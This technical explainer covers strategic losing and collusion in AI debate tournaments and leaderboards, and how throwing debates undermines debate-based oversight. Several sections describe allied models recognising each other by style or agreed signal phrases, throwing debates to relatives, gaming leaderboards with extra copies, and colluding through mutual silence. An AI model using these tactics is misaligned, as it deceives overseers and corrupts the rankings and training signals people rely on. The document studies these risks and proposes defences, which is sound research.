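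In a live system, opponents' ratings also change, so a debater can sometimes gain slightly by throwing a debate. Suppose everyone starts at 1200 and a debater throws its first debate to an ally. After 100 debates against other evenly matched opponents, its rating is less than a third of a point below what it would have been if it had won. If it now meets the ally, which hasn't debated since, the ally's rating is still 32 points higher than it would have been. Any result against the ally is then worth about 1.5 points more, so the thrower ends up about one point better off than if it had won the first debate. A Bradley–Terry fit doesn't have this problem because it uses all the results at once and ignores their order.

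Repeated throws are a bigger concern. *Achieving the Highest Possible Elo Rating* (2022) studies how high one player's rating can go in such a system. With two debaters, the gains shrink quickly, because each win adds fewer points as the loser's rating falls. At K = 32, 100 thrown debates raise the favourite's rating by about 310 points, and 1,000 raise it by only about 510. More accomplices can raise it further by first raising one another's ratings, so that their later losses to the favourite add more points.

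Some refinements of Elo do reward early losses. Glicko-2 keeps a volatility score for each player, which rises when results are erratic and makes later rating changes larger. *Opponent Indifference in Rating Systems* (2022) describes how players exploited this. They alternated wins and losses to raise their volatility while keeping their rating roughly stable, then won a few games in a row, which raised their rating far above where it had started. *An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions* (2021) presents a system that still adjusts inconsistent players' ratings faster, and proves that a higher finish in a round always leads to a higher rating.

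### When the standings decide the pairings

Neither guarantee applies if a debate's result can change later pairings. In the Bradley–Terry equations, throwing a debate would then change the numbers of debates n_ij and the later results, in addition to removing one win. In the Elo argument, the two histories would no longer contain the same opponents.

Suppose all eight debaters in the earlier Swiss gambit example start with an Elo rating of 1200 and K = 32. The debater considering the gambit finishes at 1184 if it wins its opening debate, and at 1216 if it throws that debate and then beats its two easier opponents. Elo usually gives less credit for beating weak opponents, but only after ratings have had time to separate. Here, debaters with the same record still have the same rating, so wins over the easier opponents aren't discounted.

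A rule that gives highly rated debaters priority, as Co-Scientist does with its hypotheses, can have the same effect. In a hypothetical tournament, any debater rated above 1310 gets three extra debates against the current leader, which is rated 1316. Another debater is rated 1300 and always loses to this leader. If it wins its next debate against an equal opponent, it rises to 1316 and then falls to about 1272 after the three extra debates. It finishes higher if it throws that debate, because it drops only to 1284 and avoids the leader.

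In both cases, the debater gains by using something the ratings don't yet reflect. If ratings correctly predicted the average result of every pairing, a debater's expected change in Elo would be zero against every opponent, so no opponent would be better than another. Where pairings depend on the standings, strategic losing therefore helps most early on, when ratings are still rough, and for debaters with strengths and weaknesses that a single rating can't reflect.

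### Tournaments with several prizes

The limits on collusion also need restating when several places have value. Dale, Fielding and colleagues (2022) gave the first such results in *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules with Multiple Prizes*. In their model, a rule turns the results of a round robin into a complete ranking, possibly with some randomness. The debater in place j receives a prize p_j between 0 and 1, and no place has a larger prize than the one above it. They measure manipulation by how much a coalition can raise its expected total prize by fixing the debates between its members. If only first place has a prize, this is the earlier additive limit α.

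Their rule, *Nested Randomized King of the Hill*, works like the sorting method called quicksort:

1. Pick a debater at random as the pivot.
2. Place everyone who beat the pivot above it and everyone it beat below it.
3. Repeat the procedure separately in the upper and lower groups until every place is filled.

No pair can gain more than 1/3 under this rule, whatever the prizes. The proof resembles the earlier one for Randomized King of the Hill. A pivot that beats one partner and loses to the other puts them in different groups, so their debate never matters. If their group has no such debater, fixing their debate only swaps their prospects. Otherwise, the fix can help only if one particular partner becomes the pivot first, which has a probability of at most 1/3. The fix then adds at most the difference between the top and bottom prizes. No Condorcet-consistent rule can guarantee a lower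 limit for all prize schemes, because the limit of 1/3 already applies when only first place earns a prize.

The result is much stronger if the prizes fall in equal steps from 1 for first place to 0 for last. Dale and colleagues proved that no coalition of any size can then gain anything. The key is that a debater's expected place depends only on its number of wins:

expected place = n − number of wins.

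The rule ranks a debater below one that it beat only because of three-way cycles. Suppose u beats v, v beats w and w beats u. If w is the pivot, the rule places v above u even though u beat v. If v is the pivot, it places u above w even though w beat u. These two cases are equally likely, so their effects on u's rank cancel out, and on average the number of debaters placed above u equals the number that beat it.

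With equal steps, the rule therefore awards a fixed amount per win on average. As under Altman and Kleinberg's random-debate rule, this means coalitions can't gain, because losing to outsiders only reduces their total. Unlike that rule, this one always puts an undefeated debater first.

In the example with A to E, deliberately losing to C now hurts A's own ranking. A's expected place worsens from 1 to 2, C's improves from 4 to 3, and those of B, D and E don't change. A's chance of finishing first drops from 1 to 2/5. A debater therefore can't affect a rival's expected place by losing to somebody else. It can still affect the rival's chance of finishing in a specific place. For example, B's chance of finishing first rises from 0 to 1/5, so a cutoff still leaves some room for manipulation.

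If the prize for every place is within ε of an equally spaced scale, a coalition of k debaters can gain at most 2kε. This bound is weak for a tournament that keeps the top half and drops the rest, because ε is then close to 1/2. For pairs in such a tournament, the general limit of 1/3 is more useful.

The drawback is that the lottery can produce different orders from the same results, which would be hard for anyone publishing a leaderboard to explain. After A's throw in the example, A has more wins than anyone, but the rule puts it fourth one time in five. This matters less when cycles are rare, because the rule always ranks a strictly ordered field correctly. The rule also requires fewer debates if the organisers hold them only as needed. Ranking 20 strictly ordered debaters then takes about 71 pairings on average instead of 190.

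Extending the random bracket to a full ranking works less well. *Extending Randomized Single Elimination Bracket to Multiple Prize Vectors*, by Graf, McDowell and Schechter Vera, studies two ways to do it. It proves a limit of 1/2 for one of them and of 1/3 for both under a restricted class of prizes. Coalitions can manipulate both when the prizes fall in equal steps.

### Allied entries on model leaderboards

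An owner can also gain from several entries without fixing the results of matches between them. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this on Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two anonymous models and a Bradley–Terry fit turns their votes into a ranking. At the time of the study, the top model won only 58% of its comparisons with the 20th-ranked model, a gap of about 56 Elo points, which is small enough for chance to affect the order. In an experiment from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), one copy of a model ranked several places above an identical copy, although their margins of error overlapped.

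Each copy gets its own random set of votes, and an owner who cares only about its best entry keeps the luckiest result. Hays and colleagues call this the lottery-ticket effect. A copy also gives every other model a new opponent, which can help or hurt the owner, but the effect of the new opponent shrinks as the number of votes grows. They proved that, with enough models and enough votes per pair, another copy helps the owner whenever the model has a real but uncertain chance of coming first. In the simplest case, where n owners have equally good models, submitting k copies raises an owner's chance of first place from 1/n to k/(k + n − 1). With ten owners, submitting five copies would raise it from 10% to 36%.

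Their simulations used Arena's published ratings of 1 January 2026 as the true strengths. A single extra copy moved some models up seven places or more. The benefit was larger in categories with 30 votes or fewer per pair. Luck would have less effect in a debate tournament with hundreds of debates per pairing, but a large effect in one with four per pairing, such as DebateQD.

In the earlier example of a three-way cycle, identical copies lowered their owner's chance of winning under Death Match. That example assumed fixed results, whereas the gain here comes entirely from randomness in the results.

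Hays and colleagues propose a remedy called *You-Rank-We-Rank*. Each owner ranks its own entries in advance, and no entry may score higher than one its owner ranked above it. Suppose an owner ranks copy A above copy B, and A then scores 1290 and B scores 1310. B's score is lowered to 1290. Because the owner must rank the copies before knowing which will be lucky, an extra copy brings almost no advantage.

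This doesn't stop entries from losing to each other on purpose. The owner can rank its favourite first, so that no cap applies to it, and have the others throw their debates to it. Suppose one owner has seven of 20 equally strong debaters in a round robin, and six of them throw every debate against the seventh. In the fitted ratings, the favourite is about 108 points above the 13 outsiders, while its six allies are only about 17 points below the outsiders. The favourite's lead over the outsiders is almost twice the gap between 1st and 20th place on Arena. The owner could also combine the two methods by waiting to see which copy was doing best and then having the rest lose to it.

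*Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) tested a related attack, strategic nomination, in which someone enters models to change how others rank. On recorded Arena data, it found that this attack, like strategic voting and strategic prompting, could move models substantially at low cost. It didn't try to change the live ranking. Larger leaderboards would probably need more manipulation.

Evidence from Arena applies only partly to debate. A model in Arena answers a user without seeing the other model's answer, so it can't easily choose to lose only to an ally. A debater reads its opponent's arguments and has a better chance of recognising a related model. Arena also schedules comparisons differently. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that Arena gave proprietary models more comparisons, and it recommends choosing pairs to reduce uncertainty in the ranking. That would be fairer, but the schedule would then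 depend on earlier results, so the guarantee for a fixed schedule would no longer apply.

A simpler defence against allies that throw debates to one another is to leave debates between entries with the same owner out of the fit, if organisers know who owns each entry. A Bradley–Terry rating doesn't need a result for every pair, so the remaining debates are usually enough. In the example with seven allies, the favourite would then have the same rating as everyone else. Allies with different owners could still fix their debates, and so could an owner who entered models under several names.

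## Uncertain verdicts and what debaters must know to profit

The theorems about thrown debates assume that every pair of debaters has a settled result and that conspirators know all the results in advance. Few debates meet these assumptions, because a language model usually writes a different argument each time it runs, and the verdict can depend on who judges and who speaks first. The limits on collusion still hold when results are random. If the results are also independent, a colluding pair gains less the closer the debates are to even. In practice, how much the pair can gain depends on how much it knows about the likely results, the draw, the standings and its opponents.

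### How much a verdict can vary

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) measured how speaking order affected people judging AI debates. Across 369 verdicts, the judges picked the correct side 63% of the time when it spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The experimenters had planted a bias in most of these debates, but the gap was wider in the 72 without one, at 75% against 32%. If the two orders were equally common, the first speaker won about 61% of all the debates and the correct side won only about 52%.

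Model judges can have the same weakness, and stronger models aren't always more consistent. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which covers claims about Covid and the climate, speaking order affected GPT-4o more than a much smaller Qwen model.

Changing the judge can also change the result. Roush, Gonier and colleagues (2025), in *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system*, had three models judge the same 20 debates between their system and human-written cases. The system won 85% of them according to Gemini, 80% according to Claude and 83% according to GPT-4.1. These figures are rough, since 20 single verdicts can't produce a win rate of 83%. The contest was also so one-sided that the judges had little room to disagree.

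Most of the uncertainty is in close contests. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) had a model called JEV compare 27,367 pairs of political statements in both orders. Swapping the order changed the winner in 37% of the pairs where JEV was least confident, and in none of the pairs where it gave its choice a probability above 95%. Verdicts that change with the order are also less accurate. The four model judges in *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) matched the reference answer on 60–69% of pairs where their verdict stayed the same after a swap, and on 47–51% of pairs where it changed.

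### Why the limits still hold when results are random

Suppose a rule limits a pair's gain to α for every possible set of results T. If T is random and has probability P(T), the pair's expected gain is

Σ P(T) × (gain under T) ≤ Σ P(T) × α = α.

An average of numbers that are all at most α can't exceed α. Schneider and colleagues point out that this covers coalitions of any size and correlated results, as when a competitor has a good day and wins everything. The same averaging works for monotonicity, the factor δ and the selfishness parameter λ, because each condition also compares probabilities that can be averaged over T.

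Randomness can make the true gain much smaller than α. Take three debaters in a cycle, where A is the favourite against B, B against C, and C against A. Each favourite wins with probability p. In a random bracket for three, one debater gets a bye to the final. A and B are partners, so their joint chance is whatever C's chance leaves over:

| Draw | C's chance if everyone tries | C's chance if A throws to B |
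|---|---|---|
| C has the bye | p² + (1 − p)² | 1 − p |
| A has the bye | p(1 − p) | p(1 − p) |
| B has the bye | p(1 − p) | p(1 − p) |

The throw matters only when C has the bye, and then only if A would have beaten B, which has probability p. In that case it sends B to the final instead of A. B beats C with probability p and A does so with probability 1 − p, so the pair gains p(2p − 1) in that draw. Averaged over the three draws, the gain is

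p(2p − 1)/3.

This is 0.33 at p = 1, 0.24 at p = 0.9, 0.09 at p = 0.7 and 0 at p = 0.5, where all three debates are even and it makes no difference which partner reaches the final.

The cycle is the worst case. *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules in the Probabilistic Setting*, by Kimberly Ding and Matthew Weinberg, covers tournaments of any size in which results are independent and nobody wins any debate with probability above p. In these tournaments, no pair can gain more than p(2p − 1)/3 under either the random bracket or Death Match. No Condorcet-consistent rule can guarantee a lower limit, because the gains of the three possible pairs in the cycle always add up to p(2p − 1), so some pair gains at least a third of that.

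The proof for larger fields uses the fact that whichever partner wins their debate faces the same later opponents. If m opponents remain, one partner beats them all with probability at most pᵐ and the other with probability at least (1 − p)ᵐ, a difference of at most 2p − 1. Throwing the debate changes its result with probability at most p, so once the partners meet, the throw adds at most p(2p − 1) to their combined chance of winning the tournament. The factor of 1/3 comes from the same two-to-one odds as in the proofs where results are certain. Ding and Weinberg couldn't extend the proof to King of the Hill, where one debater meets everyone at once and the remaining field depends on which partner won.

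Independence is a strong assumption when one judge decides every debate. Suppose the organiser picks one of two judges by tossing a coin. Under the first judge, A always beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and under the second every result is reversed. To anyone who doesn't know which judge was picked, each debate is an even contest, and a pair could gain nothing if the results were independent. But if A always throws its debate to B, B becomes undefeated under the first judge. Under the random bracket, the pair therefore gains 1/3 half of the time, or 1/6 on average. If the partners know which judge they have, they can choose who should throw and gain 1/3 every time. Ding and Weinberg leave the case of correlated results open, so only the general limit of 1/3 is available for a tournament with a single judge.

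Repeating debates also removes much of the protection that randomness gives. If a debater wins 55% of its single debates against an opponent, p is 0.55 and the limit is about 0.02. Khan and colleagues' tournament had 582 debates per pairing. If those debates were independent, the same debater would win the majority about 99% of the time, and the limit would rise to 0.32. To lose the pairing, it would have to deliberately lose about 30 of the roughly 320 debates it would otherwise expect to win.

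### How often model judges produce cycles

Under a Condorcet-consistent rule, fixing a match can win a debater the title only if the results contain a cycle. If a judge tossed a coin for every verdict, a quarter of all groups of three debaters would form a cycle on average. Measured rates range from close to zero to almost a quarter.

At the low end, a complete round robin of 80 responses in *JEV versus LLMs* contained 639 cycles among 82,160 groups of three. *Structuring license permissiveness from pairwise comparisons* (2026) asked several models which of two software licences was more permissive and found cycles in about 1% of 129,766 groups.

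In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) found many more. They had two OpenAI models, both long superseded, compare answers to the same instruction from trios of other models. They chose some trios with large gaps in quality and others with small ones.

| Judge | What it compared | Cyclic groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| JEV | 80 responses | 0.8% |
| Several models | software licences | about 1% |
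| GPT-4-Turbo | answers, clear gaps between all three models | 4.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | answers, three models of similar quality | 8.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | answers, all trios | 20.9–22.9% |

None of these judges was deciding a debate, where the two texts answer each other, so the rates may not carry over to debates, though the pattern probably does. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) reviewed earlier measurements in *Can LLMs Rank?* and reported that cycles are common, vary between models and tasks, and become more frequent with weaker judges.

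Position bias explains some of these cycles. Xu and colleagues found that it affected GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts on more than 96% of instructions, and that cycles became more frequent as the bias grew. With GPT-4-Turbo, judging both orders and averaging the verdicts produced 17–44% fewer cycles than assigning the order at random. Averaging didn't help the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose averaged verdicts were often close to a tie. GPT-4-Turbo also produced some cycles where order had no effect, which suggests that it applied different criteria to different pairs. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced position bias but increased cycles, while allowing ties increased both.

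Cycles in who beats whom mostly disappear when organisers add up many verdicts. Xu and colleagues compared 20 models over the whole set of instructions, judging each pair of answers in both orders, and found no cycles. They found a few when they judged each pair only once, in a random order. A tournament that decides each pairing on a handful of debates is therefore more exposed to cycles than one that uses hundreds.

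A low rate doesn't rule out a profitable fix, though. Pokharel and colleagues give the standard formula for counting cycles from each debater's number of wins, sᵢ:

number of cycles = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2.

In the superman–kryptonite tournament, where the weakest debater's only win is against the strongest, the formula gives n − 2 cycles. With 80 debaters that is 78 cycles, less than 0.1% of all groups of three. Yet under the Copeland rule, reversing that one upset raises the two debaters' joint chance of winning from 1/2 to 1. An organiser should therefore check who has beaten the leaders as well as the overall rate of cycles.

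It also matters whether the cycles would reappear if the tournament were rerun. Pokharel and colleagues distinguish consistency within a run from agreement between runs. A judge that picked a random ranking for each run and stuck to it would never produce a cycle, but its rankings would be worthless. Another judge could produce the same cycles in every run. In tests on homelessness services and emergency patients, Llama was the most consistent within a run, while Qwen's rankings varied least between runs. Conspirators can use cycles that repeat, because they can learn from an earlier tournament that C tends to beat A and lose to B. They discover a cycle caused by chance only after the verdicts are in.

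### When contestants also judge

An organiser short of capable judges may be tempted to let the contestants judge each other's debates. A debater can then award an ally a win over an outsider and keep all of its own wins. Selfishness doesn't deter it, since helping the ally doesn't reduce its own chance of winning. The limits on collusion don't apply, because they assume that a coalition controls only the debates between its members. A biased judge can rule against even an outsider who would otherwise be undefeated.

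A contestant can also judge for its own benefit. Suppose K has finished its debates with ten wins. Its closest rival also has ten wins and has one debate left, which K will judge. By ruling against the rival, K turns a likely second place into a tie for first. Counting wins is a monotone rule, but monotonicity only prevents a contestant from gaining by losing its own debates.

The obvious remedy, ensuring that a debater's verdicts never affect its own chance of winning, is incompatible with Condorcet consistency when three debaters judge one another. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, with the third debater judging each debate.

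- If B reversed its verdict, A would be undefeated and B would have no chance. B's verdict may not affect its own chance, so B has no chance in the cycle either.
- If A reversed its verdict, C would be undefeated, so A has no chance.
- If C reversed its verdict, B would be undefeated, so C has no chance.

That leaves nobody who can win, so the organiser has to bring in an outside judge or accept that an undefeated debater may miss the title.

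In a larger field run as a bracket, eliminated debaters can judge the remaining rounds because they can no longer win, although the opening round still needs outside judges. A larger field can also be split into two groups that judge each other, but this is less safe. A debater can't affect its place in its own group by judging the other, but if the group winners meet in a final, it has a reason to send through a weak opponent.

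None of this stops a judge from favouring an ally. Organisers can bar judges from debates that include entries from the same owner, and use panels of judges from several owners. Even then, judges may favour related models without planning to, since Pokharel and colleagues list self-preference among the biases of model judges.

Speaking order also matters when the debaters settle the answer themselves. *When Order Matters* (2026) studied debates in which one strong agent and two weak ones reached a majority answer. The strong agent had 21 percentage points more influence when it spoke first than when it spoke last.

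### West Germany against Austria, 1982

In one group at the 1982 World Cup, two of the four teams would advance. Algeria had won two of its three matches, and only West Germany against Austria remained. West Germany needed to win and Austria needed to avoid a heavy defeat, so a narrow West German win suited them both. West Germany scored early, and Schneider and colleagues write that both teams then essentially threw the rest of the match. Many fans were sure the teams had agreed on this beforehand, but nobody formally investigated.

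The two teams did not need an agreement, because Algeria had finished and both knew exactly which scores would send them through. Once they had one of those scores, neither had a reason to attack. Football later made the final group matches simultaneous, so teams no longer know in advance which scores will be enough.

A debate tournament that counts every debate can create the same situation. Suppose the top two debaters qualify and a rival has finished with 700 wins. A has 665 wins, B has 645, and they have 100 debates left, all against each other. A needs 36 more wins to pass the rival and B needs 56. If A wins 40 and B wins 60, both finish with 705 and the rival does not qualify.

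Organisers of AI debates can go further than football did. A round robin has a fixed schedule, so they can run all the debates at once or withhold every verdict until the last debate is over. In a Swiss tournament, organisers need each round's verdicts to pair the next round, but they don't have to show them to the debaters.

### What a late draw prevents

Conspirators can also use knowledge of the bracket. In the three-debater cycle with p = 0.9, A and B expect to gain 0.24 from a fix arranged before the draw. Once they know that C has the bye, the same fix is worth 0.72. The fix helps them only when C has the bye, which happens in one draw out of three, so knowing the draw triples the expected gain. Schneider and colleagues give three as the largest factor by which an early draw can raise the incentive in a random bracket.

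Holding the draw late doesn't change the average gain from a fix, but it makes penalties more effective. Suppose a fix carries an expected penalty worth half a title. Before the draw, A and B wouldn't agree to a fix, because they would expect to gain only 0.24 of a title. After the draw, they would go ahead only if C got the bye, because they would then gain 0.72.

This assumes that conspirators need time to agree. Schneider and colleagues assume so for athletes, and say a late draw is practical in Olympic taekwondo, which holds a whole competition in one day. Two copies of a model could instead follow a standing instruction, such as "A always loses to B", without knowing the draw. When C doesn't have the bye, the instruction doesn't hurt the pair, because A and B can meet only in the final, where one of them will win the title anyway. A late draw is therefore a poor defence against alliances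 that existed before the tournament, though it works well against those that form during it.

A standing instruction to throw helps the pair only if it names the right debater. If B throws to A instead, the pair sends the wrong partner to meet C and loses (1 − p)(2p − 1)/3, which is about 0.03 at p = 0.9. A pair that tossed a coin to decide who should throw would still gain about 0.11 on average. Mistakes do little harm because the win stays within the pair. In the Swiss gambits that Cseh and colleagues simulated, by contrast, a lone player gave the points to somebody else, and hardly any gambits helped the player once results were uncertain. Unpredictable results therefore protect better against a debater acting alone than against a pair.

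### Hidden standings and anonymous opponents

Hiding the standings is easy with language models. A model that starts each debate with no record of the previous ones doesn't know its own score or anyone else's. If it keeps a memory, it can infer some of the standings, because a Swiss tournament pairs debaters with similar records. It may also know from published leaderboards which models are usually strong. Hidden standings wouldn't stop a model from following an instruction to lose that it was given before the tournament, but they would prevent allies from waiting to see which of them was doing best and then losing to that one.

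Anonymity is meant to keep a debater from knowing when it faces an ally. Removing the names may not be enough, because the debater still reads its opponent's arguments and could recognize the model by its style. The remaining protection depends on how accurately debaters recognize their allies and how many allies there are.

Suppose a debater in a round robin of 20 recognises 90% of its allies, mistakes 10% of strangers for allies, and throws every debate against an opponent it thinks is an ally. With one ally, it would throw an average of 0.9 debates to the ally and 1.8 to strangers, so most of the debates it threw would benefit strangers. With six allies, the number each of the seven GPT-4-Turbo variants in Khan and colleagues' tournament would have, it would throw 5.4 debates to allies and only 1.3 to strangers. Anonymity thus works much better against collusion by an isolated pair than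 by a large family of related models.

Relatives also have to know which of them should win. If all seven variants write in the same style and each tries to lose to the others, none of them benefits. They could decide by something visible in the debate, such as who speaks first, but this gives no advantage if every pair debates twice with the order reversed. To help a particular favourite, they must tell it apart from the others, either by finer differences in style or by a signal such as an agreed phrase. Whether models can coordinate covertly in this way is an empirical question.

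An organiser could have a neutral model rewrite both sides' arguments before the opponent sees them. That would remove many stylistic clues and most phrases the debaters had agreed to use as signals. But it could weaken a good argument or alter a quotation, and either change could decide the debate in a format like Khan and colleagues', where the judge relies on verified quotations. Rewriting also wouldn't hide a signal in the choice of arguments, because a faithful rewrite has to preserve that choice.

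## What debaters are rewarded for and how a thrown debate affects the answer

A debater that knows how to profit from a thrown debate still needs a reason to throw one. The argument that AI debaters will lose strategically has four premises:

1. The debater's reward depends on its final standing in the tournament.
2. Losing a debate can improve that standing or an ally's.
3. The debater values the improvement.
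4. It can plan the loss, or learn it in training.

Final standings often have no effect on the debaters. Khan et al. and Cao and Zhao both ranked finished models, and no model changed because of where it placed. OpenAI's original proposal uses debate for training, but it rewards the winner of each debate and has no standings. Standings matter when organisers use them to decide what to keep, as in DebateQD, or when a developer uses a leaderboard to choose between versions of a model.

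Debaters may also gain little by losing on purpose. In plain round robins and brackets, losing never helps a lone debater win the title. A coalition can win it by throwing debates only if the results contain a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A, which is rare when each pairing combines many verdicts. This objection is weaker for lower places and for cutoffs, where even an undefeated debater may have more wins than it needs and can give one to an ally.

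A debater whose reward depends on its rank may still not care about its rank. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some outputs and penalising others. This makes rewarded behaviour more likely, but it doesn't necessarily make the model want the reward. A model may argue to win only because its prompt tells it to, in which case it has no motive to lose. But an owner who cares about the ranking can instruct one entry to lose to another, so a model may throw a debate even if it doesn't care about its own rank.

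The last premise is doubtful because a profitable throw is hard to plan and hard to learn. Planning one requires accurate predictions, as the simulated Swiss gambits showed. Learning by trial takes many tournaments. Suppose that a throw raises the final reward by 0.05 on average, and that rewards vary between tournaments with a standard deviation of 0.5. It would take about 800 tournaments with the throw and 800 without for the difference to reach two standard errors. However, a model that can reason about the rules might not need any trials.

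Trained debaters don't always learn the behaviour their rewards were designed to produce. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models in prover–estimator debate, in which one model breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. Although the rewards followed the theory, the models settled on strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information. This makes it less likely that models would learn a complicated tournament strategy by trial and error, but it also makes a well-designed reward less reassuring, since the models may learn something other than the intended behaviour.

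### Three ways to reward a debater

Organisers can reward each debate, reward the final rank, or keep the top-ranked strategies and discard the rest. A thrown debate has different consequences under each scheme:

| Scheme | What the thrower gives up | What it can gain |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum reward for each debate | The reward for that debate | Nothing, if debates are trained separately |
| Reward for final rank | Nothing, if it has wins to spare | A better place for itself under some formats, or for an ally |
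| Selection of top-ranked strategies | Nothing, if it stays above the cutoff | Survival of a close relative |

In a *zero-sum* debate, one side's gain is the other's loss, as when the winner receives +1 and the loser −1. With those rewards, throwing a debate lowers the thrower's reward by 2. If training uses only the reward from that debate, no later benefit can offset that, and the losing arguments become less likely whoever the opponent was. Two allies can't raise their joint reward either, because it is zero whichever of them wins. The random-debate rule protects against coalitions in much the same way, since it amounts to a fixed reward per win.

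This still works in *self-play*, where copies of one network argue both sides. Standard training rewards each side's arguments according to that side's own result, so the network becomes less likely to repeat the losing side's arguments, even though it also argued the winning side.

OpenAI also considered debaters that remember earlier debates. If two debaters meet repeatedly for zero-sum rewards, neither can do better than to treat each debate as a separate game. A debater that concedes a debate loses reward, and its opponent has no reason to concede one in return, because it would lose just as much.

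The argument doesn't hold for a tournament in which results decide the pairings. In the earlier Swiss example, the debater loses its next two debates if it wins the first, but wins both if it throws the first. With a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the throw raises its total from −1 to +1. If training adds up a debater's rewards over the whole tournament, it can reinforce the throw even though each debate is zero-sum. Training on each debate separately prevents this, and so does fixing the schedule in advance, provided that other results stay the same.

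Rewarding debaters for their final rank brings back the manipulations described in earlier sections. Training then rewards everything a debater did in the tournament according to its final rank, including weak arguments in a debate it lost. Under Nested Randomized King of the Hill, a coalition gains nothing if the reward rises by the same amount with each rank, but rewarding each win in a full round robin is a simpler way to remove that gain.

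A debater rewarded only for its own rank gains nothing when another copy wins, so its reward gives it no reason to help that copy. If the developer instead rewards a group of copies for their average result, each copy does have a reason to help, because its partner's gain then counts as much as its own loss. This corresponds to a selfishness parameter λ of 0.

Selection works differently, because a strategy succeeds by leaving more copies or variants of itself. Take a round robin of six strategies in which the top three survive. A and B are close variants of the same strategy, and B beats everyone:

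| | Wins if everyone tries | Wins if B throws to A |
|---|---|---|
| B | 5 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 4 |
| A | 2 | 3 |
| D | 2 | 2 |
| E | 1 | 1 |
| F | 1 | 1 |

If every debater tries to win, A and D tie for the last surviving place, so on average 1.5 of the two variants, A and B, survive. If B throws its debate to A, both are certain to survive. B loses nothing because it was safely above the cutoff. If the next generation inherits the habit of losing to a relative when it is safe to do so, it could spread.

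This is an inference from how selection works, not an experimental result. Such a strategy would have to appear, and a debater using it would have to recognise its relatives during a debate and have some idea of the standings. The instructions in DebateQD don't give debaters either kind of information.

The advantage would also be limited in DebateQD. Because Reedi and colleagues kept half of every family, a family couldn't expand by having its members help one another. A win given to one member could save it only by displacing another. Very close variants could still gain at the expense of more distant ones in the same family. A single cutoff for all families would remove this protection.

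### Why oversight by debate needs both sides to try

When people use debates to rank competitors, a thrown debate gives a competitor the wrong rank. People can also use debate for *oversight*, which means supervising AI systems whose answers they can't check directly. OpenAI proposed training models on the judge's verdicts so that they learn to give answers that survive an opponent's criticism. After training, a model can answer without a debate. A thrown debate during training can therefore reward a false answer and make the model more likely to give similar answers later.

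The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which helps only if the opponent refutes the lie. OpenAI illustrated the claim with a game in which two debaters see a picture of a cat or a dog and the judge doesn't. Each debater may reveal one pixel to the judge during the whole debate. If one lies about a pixel's colour, the other can reveal that pixel and win. If the other doesn't, the judge can take the silence as an admission that the claim is true. Lying proved extremely difficult in informal games between people. But an opponent that wanted to lose could stay silent, and the judge could then accept the lie as true.

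A debater can throw a debate with one deliberate bad choice. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below some very large number, and the judge can't count them. She splits the range in half and states a count for each half. If her total is false, at least one of these counts is also false, and Bob picks the half he says is wrong. They repeat this until one number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime. If Bob always picks a false count, a false total leads to a false claim about that last number, which the judge can catch. But if he deliberately picks a correct count once, Alice can answer truthfully from then on, and the judge's check won't expose her false total.

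OpenAI's theoretical result is that debate can in principle settle a very large class of problems with a limited judge, assuming both sides play optimally. The judge sees only one of a vast number of possible lines of argument, and that line is informative because each side has chosen the arguments that are best for it.

Rewards that aren't zero-sum can give both debaters a reason to hold back. OpenAI considered rewarding both when both seem honest, but warned that they could then agree on statements that sound consistent but are false. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, describe the incentive as "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me". This incentive can arise if both debaters receive a reward when both answers look good, or a penalty when the debate is inconclusive.

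Suppose two debaters defend flawed answers. A win scores +1 and a loss −1, but each debater gets 0.5 if the judge finds no fault in either answer. If both point out the other's flaw, each wins half the time and averages 0. If both keep quiet, each gets 0.5. If only one keeps quiet, the other gets 1, so mutual silence is unstable in a single debate. Debaters that meet repeatedly could sustain it, as could copies of a model that make the same choice in the same situation. Under a zero-sum reward, mutual silence can't benefit both debaters.

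Kovařík and Carey suggest a second debate about whether a debater argued fairly, but note that this may be harder to judge than the original question.

A shared reward can also make losing useful. In one version of DebateQD, Reedi and colleagues rated strategies in pairs by how often the judge picked the correct answer. A debater assigned the wrong answer would therefore help its pair by throwing the debate. But strategies that competed to persuade the judge did as well or better on new questions, and the gap between their performance on training and test questions was up to 13.94% smaller. The experiment evolved only the debaters' instructions, so it doesn't show how models trained on the two rewards would compare.

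### Guarantees that cover one debate

Theorists have proved that honest debaters can win under various protocols, but the proofs apply to debaters that try to win the debate they are in. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), for example, defines a separate zero-sum game for each question, in which each side's payoff is its probability of winning. The side with the correct answer has the higher expected payoff, which justifies training by self-play. The game does not include a debater's ranking or an ally's result.

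*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) explicitly assumes that each agent simply wants the judge to choose it. In the paper's example, a politician asks two economists for four historical cases each. One economist has 32 cases to draw on and the other has 8. Both can supply four, so the politician can't tell from the cases which side has more evidence.

The politician therefore highlights some sets of four cases at random, each with a probability of about 0.45%, and announces them in advance. A highlighted set beats one that isn't highlighted, and the politician also announces a randomly chosen winner for each pair of highlighted sets. The economist with 32 cases can form 35,960 sets, of which about 162 are highlighted on average. The economist with 8 can form only 70, of which 0.3 are highlighted on average. If both know which cases the other has,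 the stronger economist can almost always find a set that beats anything the weaker one can submit. Heckett and Conitzer show that a rule of this kind can pick the right side at least 99.99% of the time.

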